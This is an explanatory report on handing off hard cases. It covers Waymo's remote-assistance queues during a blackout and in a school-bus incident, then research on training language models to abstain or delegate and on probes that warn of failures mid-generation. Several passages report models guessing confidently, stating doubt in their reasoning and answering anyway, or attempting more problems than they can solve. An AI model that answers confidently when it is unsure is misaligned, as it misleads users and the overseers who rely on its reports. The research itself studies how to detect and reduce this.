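Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 40 a minute. On a normal day, an average of 20 requests arrive each minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, the count varies from minute to minute by about √20, or 4.5, and hardly ever reaches 40, so the agents appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

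A blackout then triples the rate to 60 requests a minute. The queue grows by 20 cars every minute, and after half an hour there are

(60 − 40) × 30 = 600 cars waiting.

A car that joins the queue at this point will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Even if the power comes back immediately and requests return to 20 a minute, the agents will need another half hour to clear the backlog.

The example assumes that cars keep arriving at dark signals at the same rate. In a real fleet, waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue would eventually level off, but only because much of the fleet had stopped.

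On the second day, unlike the first, the failures have a common cause. Cars with the same software tend to get stuck on the same things, so when a blackout puts hundreds of them in front of dark signals, their handbacks arrive together. Average waiting times from ordinary days are a poor guide to what happens then. In the chain of four links, the receiver's chance of coping with a warning therefore falls as more cars ask for help at once, so it can't be treated as a fixed number like 90%.

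This also complicates the rules for deferral described earlier, which compare the system's accuracy with the receiver's on one input at a time. Asking causes little delay when an agent is free. But if an answer will take 15 minutes and the car is stopped in an intersection, a car with fairly high confidence that the way is clear might do better to go, or to pull over before asking.

In the example, Waymo could keep up by employing 30 agents instead of 20 or by having the cars ask a third less often. Responding early also helps, because only 100 cars are waiting five minutes into the surge, compared with 1,100 after 55 minutes, which is about how long Waymo took to suspend its service after requests surged. According to the company's filing, a sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context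 and reduces the number of questions they send.

At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized for its poor communication and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said the company can add agents as demand rises. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said in testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco that Waymo had not stopped the service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. But the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) noted that the company declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Without this information, outsiders can't check whether the changes would be enough for another blackout of the same size.

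California now requires robotaxi companies to respond to emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The 30-second limit doesn't cover the time cars spend waiting for remote staff to answer their requests for help. In Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, called for additional permits for fleets above a certain size, so that operators would have to show they can handle large-scale failures.

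An earthquake could be worse than a blackout because it might also cut the cars off from the agents, in which case hiring more agents would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December outage affected cellular networks as well as traffic lights.

A company can take cars off the road before they need help if it can predict the trouble. Heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco area on November 18, 2026. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another that was disabled. The storm and the blackout were too different to compare fairly, but a weather forecast gives a company hours to prepare, while a car requesting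 help at a dark traffic signal gives it no advance warning.

### School buses in Austin

In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo traced the violations to software it released on August 20. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, Waymo explains that the cars correctly slowed or stopped for the bus, but then sometimes drove on because the new software classified them as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

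The recall report does not mention remote assistance, and the fault it describes could occur without a car asking an agent for help, because the software wrongly concluded that the car should move. All 3,067 affected cars had the same fault, but the violations happened one at a time because the cars met school buses on different streets and different days. A shared fault overwhelms remote staff only when something triggers it in many cars at once.

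Waymo updated the cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. But the Austin school district had counted 23 violations by late January, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

One of these violations did involve a request for help. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

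Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for it and asked the right question in time, so the first three steps worked, but the remote agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account describes a remote exchange only in this incident, so it does not establish how often cars asked for help in the others or how often agents were wrong.

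NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026) because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

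Most of the violations came after the fix, but it may still have had some effect. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, so the later violations may have occurred over a much longer period. The total count is not public, and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

Waymo emphasizes that its agents only advise and that the car decides. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The January incident supports him, because the car was free to reject the wrong answer but drove on.

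A car has good reason to be careful with such an answer. Suppose its software is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. If the agent says "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

That is far too high for a car to drive past a bus where children may be crossing. If a second agent had to agree before the car moved, and the two made mistakes independently, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. But each question would then take up two agents. If Waymo applied this to every request, the 20 agents in the queue example would clear 20 requests a minute instead of 40. It would make more sense to reserve the second check for cases like school buses, where a wrong "No" could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" would only make the car wait briefly.

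## Language models trained to hand over questions they cannot answer

Language models that are unsure more often answer than ask for help, and the way developers grade them may be a large part of the reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

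### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40. It scores about 70 if it guesses on those 40 and 60 if it declines to answer them, so a developer who chooses by score will prefer the version that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

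They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with the confidence target t stated in the instructions. An answer then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its own formula gives 3). The model that guesses now scores 60 + 10 − 3 × 30 = −20, and the one that declines still scores 60. This is Chow's rule in different units, with t = 1 − d. Kalai and colleagues want such penalties in the mainstream tests, because a few special tests for made-up answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

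A penalty gives the model a reason to decline, but, as with Chow's rule, an overconfident model will still answer when it shouldn't.

### Predicting success from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to estimate, before it answers a question, the probability that its answer will be correct. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the training target, so a question with 20 correct answers got a target of 20/30. They then added an output to the network, called P(IK) for the probability that "I know", and trained the network to predict the target from the question.

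The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) in separating the questions a 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from those it usually got wrong.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Predicting a missing word (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

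With training on trivia alone, P(IK) carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. Adding training examples from a task helped a great deal on that task. P(IK) also depended on what was in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, adding the relevant Wikipedia article raised it from 18% to 78%.

It is less clear that P(IK) measured the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on the questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was only about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on the questions the other got right. Much of P(IK) may therefore have reflected a question's general difficulty, which is about the same for every model.

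Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trained language models to decline questions they couldn't answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method in two stages. Developers first find the questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them. The trained models became better at declining such questions, including on tasks outside the training data. Replying "I don't know" hands a question over only when someone else then takes it.

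### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

Some questions have no definite answer for anyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at a dose of 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, while others leave out a necessary detail or ask about events after the model's training. The team made some of the math questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of an ordinary problem. A second language model judged whether each reply withheld a definite answer, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

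None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. They declined to answer almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing information. Size hardly mattered, since versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop appeared even in math and science, the subjects that such training targets. When one of the reasoning models had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

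Two pairs of models are a small sample, but a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Tülu 3's developers released copies of the model saved after each stage of training, and abstention fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This drop is expected under the grading argument, because rewarding only correct answers applies the same binary grading during training.

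The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports the same mismatch and shows that monitoring the model and intervening while it generates made it abstain more often.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. In a newer experiment, described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 whether they would solve a math problem themselves or pass it to a stronger model. Every model chose to attempt more problems than it could solve. These problems did have answers, so the models were overconfident about hard questions that a stronger model could have helped with.

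### Training the choice between solving and delegating

Yang and colleagues then trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to make this choice well. The procedure has four steps:

1. The original model tries each training question five times. A math question counts as solvable if at least one attempt is right. A multiple-choice science question needs three, because a model can guess the right option.
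2. The model reads a question and decides, before attempting it, whether to solve or delegate.
3. Training pushes its decisions toward the labels from step 1.
4. The trained model tries the test questions five times, and the team judges its decisions against these new results.

They compared two ways to carry out step 3. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce either the label alone or a written explanation followed by the label. The explanation comes from the model itself or from a larger "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own assessment and receives +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

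The reinforcement learning algorithm compares 16 tries at the same decision, with a reward of 1 for each right decision and −1 for each wrong one. If 12 are right and 4 are wrong, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right decision then gets a weight of (1 − 0.5)/0.87 = 0.58, and each wrong one (−1 − 0.5)/0.87 = −1.73, so training makes the wrong decision less likely. If all 16 tries agree, the model learns nothing from them. This was a problem because the untrained Qwen3 models chose to solve almost every question. The team therefore began training with the questions on which the tries disagreed, which were only 183 of 2,260 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model still attempted 484 of the 490 test questions after training.

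Yang and colleagues score the decisions with F1, which combines precision (how many of the questions a model delegates it really can't solve) and recall (how many of the questions it can't solve it delegates):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They calculate this separately for "delegate" and "solve", then average the two. A model that attempts every problem therefore scores poorly. Qwen3-4B, for example, would score 0.43 on math this way. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. "Ability kept" is its problem-solving accuracy after training, as a share of its accuracy before.

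| Training | F1, math | Ability kept, math | F1, science | Ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 100% | 0.46 | 100% |
| Label only | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.49 | 37.3% |
| Label with own explanation | 0.68 | 91.9% | 0.61 | 89.5% |
| Label with teacher's explanation | 0.69 | 73.1% | 0.55 | 81.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 98.8% | 0.67 | 102.1% |

Label-only training nearly destroyed the model's ability to do math, perhaps because it teaches the model to respond to a math problem with a single word. Across all six models, label-only training preserved an average of 34% of their math ability and 20% of their science ability, while reinforcement learning fully preserved both.

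Reinforcement learning's F1 advantage over supervised training was much smaller for larger models. On math, it beat the best supervised method by only 0.77 to 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 to 0.73 for the 14-billion-parameter one. On science, the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher with supervised training on its own explanations (0.61) than with reinforcement learning (0.57). The results are therefore a weak guide to which method would work best for the much larger models that most people use.

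A probe would avoid the damage because it reads the model's activations without changing the model. In a separate set of runs on math, a probe scored 0.70 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. It also trailed on science, by about 0.11 for both models. Reinforcement learning gave the best predictions, but it changes the network that solves the problems, so it matters whether the training harms that network.

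### Labels that go out of date

The labels in step 1 describe the original model, but training changes it. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions, and training teaches it exactly which 70. If the same training leaves it able to solve only 14 of those, 56 of its 70 decisions to answer are now wrong, even though its self-assessment still matches the old labels perfectly.

Something close to this happened to Qwen3-4B on science. During label-only training, its F1 against the original labels kept rising while its F1 against fresh labels fell and its accuracy collapsed. With reinforcement learning, both F1 scores rose and accuracy held steady. A team that tested against its old labels would have thought the label-only method was working.

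Even fresh labels contain noise. If a model solves a math problem on 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Two rounds of testing on an unchanged model would disagree about this problem 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 44% of the time. Yang and colleagues estimated that chance alone would change 5.4% of labels across their math and coding tests. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% had changed, so they found no sign that training had shifted which questions the models could solve.

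The same example shows that "solvable" is a loose term. The problem will usually be labeled solvable, so the model is trained to attempt it, but a user normally gets only one answer, and that answer would be wrong four times out of five.

Training a model to recognize its limits also changes the model, so what it learned about those limits can go out of date, as the error predictor did after the software update in the earlier example. The remedy is to test the model again after every round of training, as Yang and colleagues did. This is easy for math problems with known answers, but much harder when a person has to judge each attempt.

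### The right number of handbacks on the wrong questions

Comparing how often such a model delegates with how often it would fail can mislead a developer, because the two rates can match even when the model delegates the wrong questions. After training with a teacher's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the math questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions to solve or delegate were right.

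These figures imply that the model delegated about 18 of every 100 questions, including 10 it could have solved itself. Of the 18 it couldn't solve, it delegated only 7 and attempted about 11. If it had attempted every question, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

A model can also get a good score by recognizing where a question comes from. The math test mixes school problems with questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong students, so a model can do fairly well by delegating anything that looks like an AIME question. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source. Qwen3-4B's F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while fully random decisions scored 0.47. About two thirds of the gain over chance therefore came from how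 often the model delegated questions from each source, and the rest from telling questions within a source apart.

### New subjects and other models

The trained models kept some of this skill outside the subject they had trained on. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.79 on math after training only on science, nearly as high as after training on math. Training only on math and testing on science gave weaker results, with 0.63 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.51 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

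Programming differed more from the training subjects. On 722 Python problems, math training raised the smaller model's F1 from 0.36 to 0.64, and science training raised the larger model's from 0.41 to 0.63. Before training, neither model delegated more than two problems, although they solved fewer than 17% of the hard ones. Afterward, they attempted 11% to 33% of the hard problems. They were still too confident on medium-difficulty problems, where the math-trained 4-billion-parameter model attempted 80% and solved 32%.

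Yang and colleagues also tested whether such training might teach only which questions are hard for everyone, a doubt raised earlier about P(IK). They measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. The trained models' decisions followed their own success rates more closely than OLMoE's. The partial correlation was 0.22 to 0.32 with their own rates, holding OLMoE's fixed, and 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's, holding their own fixed. A rule that delegated the same number of problems, but chose the ones OLMoE solved least often, scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the trained models. The models therefore learned something about their own abilities, though the effect is modest.

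### When the stronger model fails too

Handing over a question helps only if the receiver is more likely to answer it correctly. On math, Qwen3-1.7B answered 60% of the test questions correctly by itself, and a model more than a hundred times its size answered 86% correctly. When the trained small model handed over 96 of the 490 questions, the pair answered 73% correctly. Handing over 96 questions at random would have given 65%.

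The results were less favorable in science, where Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of answers. The larger model that received its handbacks could correct 29.9 percentage points of these, and both models failed on the other 19.2 points. Even if the small model had handed back exactly the questions it would fail, nearly two fifths of those handbacks would still have ended in a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried a different reward, based on both models' success rates and a price λ for each handback. Delegation then pays only when

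P(receiver is right) − P(model is right) > λ.

If λ, the penalty for delegating, is 0.3, the small model should hand over a question only when the receiver's success rate is more than 30 percentage points higher than its own. It should hand over a question on which it succeeds 20% of the time and the receiver 90%, but keep one with rates of 20% and 40%, even though it will probably fail. This rule adds a penalty to the one Mozannar and Sontag derived for classifiers. Models trained this way made better use of the receiver than the alternatives, but at higher penalties they stopped delegating altogether.

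### Thresholds at equal coverage

Developers can also skip training the model to abstain, let it draft an answer, and withhold the draft if a confidence score falls below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared this approach with trained abstention on three sets of factual questions. The paper compared the two at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), because a model that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer errors even if it is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

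At equal coverage, a method can have a lower error rate because it gives better answers or because it is better at choosing which questions to decline. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. An abstention-trained model also declines 30 questions, including 24 that the original got wrong, but training has corrected 5 of the other 16 errors. Its error rate is 11/70, or 16%, entirely because its answers improved, as it is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

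TruthRL is a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model had got 84.3% of the questions wrong that the TruthRL-trained model declined. A threshold on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, did equally well at 84.6%. A threshold on the plain probability of the answer reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

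The team then trained models only to answer correctly and added the threshold afterward, using a probe that predicts whether the drafted answer is right. The table shows the average error rate among answered questions, with coverage matched to each abstention-trained model. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method for abstention.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
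|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning did worse than a threshold applied to the model it started from. The results for TruthRL were closer. Across three versions of TruthRL, a threshold applied after accuracy training won 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. That lead came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

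A threshold is also easier to adjust. TruthRL's default reward is the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. If declining scores r points instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with r = 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which should make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%, 50% and 25% respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than 5 points among the three versions. The arithmetic is sound, but training did not make the models follow it in this experiment.

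Thresholds can also become outdated after a model is trained further. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' confidence signals, particularly in Llama, and the probe kept working because the team refitted it to the trained model.

The comparison did not include the solve-or-delegate training of Yang and colleagues, whose models decide before they draft anything. Their tests suggest that a draft is worth having. For Qwen3-4B on math, checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave an F1 of 0.78, close to the 0.80 from reinforcement learning. On science, it gave 0.75, well above the 0.64 from reinforcement learning. But this check requires five full solutions, while the trained model uses about 150 tokens to decide on a math question. A chatbot can withhold a bad draft before anyone reads it, so the extra computation seems justified for high-stakes questions. Deciding first makes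 more sense when each attempt takes a lot of resources or there are very many queries.

### Hard questions and named weaknesses

All of this training concerns whether a model will get a particular question right, and the labels "solve" and "delegate" do not name a failure regime. The closest thing to a failure regime in these experiments is the source of the math questions, which the models learned to recognize on their own. Yang and colleagues did not give a model a developer's list of weaknesses or test whether it delegated more often on questions involving those weaknesses.

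General confidence signals can fail on a particular kind of question. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small models to check their own answers. On difficult science questions, self-checking gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, self-checking raised the AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667. For two of the five models, self-checking on these questions was worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.363 and 0.494. A developer could include questions that invite a popular misconception on a list of known failure regimes.

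Training on such a list could work. A question that the model gets wrong five times out of five is labeled "delegate" however confident the model was, so the labels include the confident errors that sampling misses. The P(IK) results also show how much a model can gain from examples of a specific task. A simpler method has already had some success. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described situations in which it should not give a definite answer, and both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often.

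But the model would also need to know who should receive the question. In the earlier example of a contract term defined on a missing page, a stronger model may also misread the term, so the question should go to the person who has the page.

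## Warnings raised while a language model is generating

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempt 50 math problems five times each, and it gave both right and wrong answers on 18 of them. A model that decides from the question alone whether to delegate cannot distinguish the right attempts from the wrong ones, but a monitor that runs while the model writes might.

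A failure monitor can do three jobs. *Response classification* judges the finished answer, *failure detection* catches a failure that has already started, and *early warning* signals a failure before its *onset*, the token at which it begins. If a 2,000-token answer starts to repeat itself at token 800, an alarm at token 700 is an early warning with a lead time of 100 tokens, and an alarm at token 900 is a detection.

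A warning can come just before the harm, such as a false statement reaching the reader or an agent sending an e-mail, because software can pause the language model for as long as whoever receives the warning needs to react. A driver needs more notice because the car keeps moving in the meantime.

### Repetition loops in three models

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) built a test called PREWARN that scores the three jobs separately. They tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or passage until it reaches its length limit. They gave 3,630 prompts to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and sampled ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each prompt. On the main test prompts, 3% of Apertus's responses ended in a loop, compared with 8% of Llama's and 9% of Mistral's.

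A larger language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the test responses that had reached the limit. The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible. This convention is strict because a later onset would make every alarm look earlier.

The team's monitor is a probe that gives each token a score between 0 and 1. They trained it to fire from 256 tokens before the onset onward. They then set the threshold as low as possible while keeping false alarms within a budget:

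share of healthy responses with at least one alarm ≤ 5%

The false-alarm budget is hard to meet because it applies to whole responses. A healthy response of 1,000 tokens gives the probe 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and a single one counts the whole response against the budget.

For comparison, the team included a rule that raises an alarm at token 4,096, based only on the length of the response. Every loop in the data reaches that length and few healthy responses do, so the rule classifies finished responses almost perfectly. But its alarm always comes too late to serve as a warning, because by then the loop has filled the rest of the response. The table compares this rule with the probe and with a version of the probe that has *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights trained in the layers below the probe.

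| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus | Probe with adapters | 0.9982 | 72% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama | Probe with adapters | 0.9948 | 58% | 182 tokens before |
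| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe with adapters | 0.9952 | 39% | 44 tokens after |

The AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it uses only the highest token score in each response, regardless of that token's position. De Negri and colleagues showed this by deleting every other score. The AUROC stayed the same, but almost all the early warnings disappeared.

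The same problem can arise in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment.

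On Mistral, the probes found no clear sign of an approaching loop and worked better at detecting loops that had already started. Late detection is still useful because the main harm of a loop is wasted computation. An alarm 108 tokens into a loop that would otherwise run for more than 3,000 prevents most of that waste. A late alarm is much less useful if the first token of the failure does the damage.

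### What the adapters and simpler rules added

Adding adapters to the probe raised the share of flagged tokens among the 256 before a loop's onset from 19% to 52%, with both versions reading the same layer of Apertus. The share of loops with an alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%, because most of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early flag. The adapters also require a second pass through part of the network, while the plain probe reads activations that the model computes anyway.

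Some of the added flags came more than a thousand tokens before the onset. On Apertus, they may reflect an early sign that the response will go wrong. On Llama, healthy responses that ran long enough were flagged at a similar rate, so the adapted probes may partly measure length.

The team also tested simpler rules that need no training. Some count repeated words or phrases, and others measure how confidently the model predicts the next token. Repetition appears only after the loop has completed a cycle, and confidence rises only once the model is copying itself. None of these rules warned before the onset much more often than random alarms did. On Apertus, the best rule's first alarm came before the onset in 30% of the loops it flagged, compared with 25% for random alarms.

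### The price of an earlier alarm

The table shows how much earlier the plain probe's median first alarm comes when the budget allows more false alarms.

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 tokens after | 250 tokens after | 300 tokens after |
| 5% | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| 10% | 253 tokens before | 368 tokens before | 57 tokens after |

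About 32 of every 1,000 Apertus responses end in a loop. If false alarms are limited to 5% of the responses that don't loop, the probe warns before about 21 of the loops and raises about 48 false alarms. With a 1% limit, it warns before about 13 loops and raises about 10 false alarms. The 1% limit is probably better if each alarm interrupts a person. If the alarm only makes the software restart the answer, 48 unnecessary restarts per 1,000 responses may be acceptable. De Negri and colleagues have not tested what happens when software acts on the alarms.

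The warnings were also less dependable on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On programming and medical questions, which the team had left out of the training data, the plain probe warned before only 20% of Llama's loops and 12% of Mistral's. A version with adapters warned before 95% of Llama's loops on programming problems but only 2% on medical questions, so a developer who had tested it only on programming would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on other unfamiliar prompts.

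### Early commitment and growing uncertainty

Loops are easy to recognize once they start, but a wrong chain of reasoning can look normal, so researchers have looked for signs of error in the model's uncertainty. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's final answer would be wrong, using the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. One version used the probabilities from the first 128 tokens of reasoning, another used those from the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. They compared each version with one that used the whole reasoning.

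They found two patterns across 23 settings, each a model paired with a set of exam or programming questions:

- In 14 settings, an early portion predicted failure better than the whole. Thoria and colleagues call this *committed failure*, because the model appears to settle on a wrong path early and later tokens mostly add noise.
- In the other nine, prediction generally improved as the classifier saw more text. They call this *persistent uncertainty*, because doubt builds up throughout the reasoning.

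A monitor can decide early in cases of committed failure, since waiting does not improve the prediction. Early alarms are less reliable under persistent uncertainty, so the developer has to choose between more mistakes and a later warning.

The framework's predictions held in 20 of the 23 settings, and the other three were close to a tie. This result is weaker than it sounds because the team sorted the settings using much the same comparison that they then tested, and picked the best of several early portions. The pooled advantage of the early portion was also small, 0.013 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with a tie, though, the earlier alarm would be preferable because it gives a warning sooner without losing accuracy.

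The patterns describe sets of questions, so they do not show when a model commits on a particular question. Thoria and colleagues also excluded settings where models failed too rarely or too often for a reliable estimate.

They argue that repeated sampling, which did little to flag errors on redefined everyday words, may also miss committed failures. Their own test gives this only limited support. On graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 answers scored about 0.78 at predicting failure, while uncertainty within a single answer scored about 0.42. Agreement was the better predictor for all three models tested, including the one with committed failures. Combining the two signals raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045.

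Yuan and colleagues found similar patterns in models' activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between a probe's scores for right and wrong reasoning was widest at the first step. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the reasoning went on. For the smaller model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79 after one step, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given the text of that step. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

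Part of that early signal may come from the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in the reasoning add little across questions once difficulty is taken into account. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which a monitor must do to improve on a decision made from the question alone.

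Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to correct the errors, with little success. Even when the models retried exactly the answers that were wrong, accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Replacing activations with ones from a successful attempt made the output incoherent. These results suggest that after an alarm, the problem should usually go to a person or a stronger model instead of back to the same model.

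### Gnosis and the first 40% of an answer

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces a more elaborate monitor called Gnosis. Across the whole answer, it reads the activations in the model's last layer and the attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. It compresses both to a fixed size and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and leaves the model it monitors unchanged.

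Ghasemabadi and Niu's detector had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.96 on competition math for three small Qwen models, and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on trivia and mostly lower on a broad academic test. A check took about 25 milliseconds even on very long answers, compared with 1 to 2.5 seconds for a separate 8-billion-parameter judge model. A version trained on the smallest Qwen model also worked well on larger ones, but the researchers do not expect it to transfer to unrelated models or very different styles of answer.

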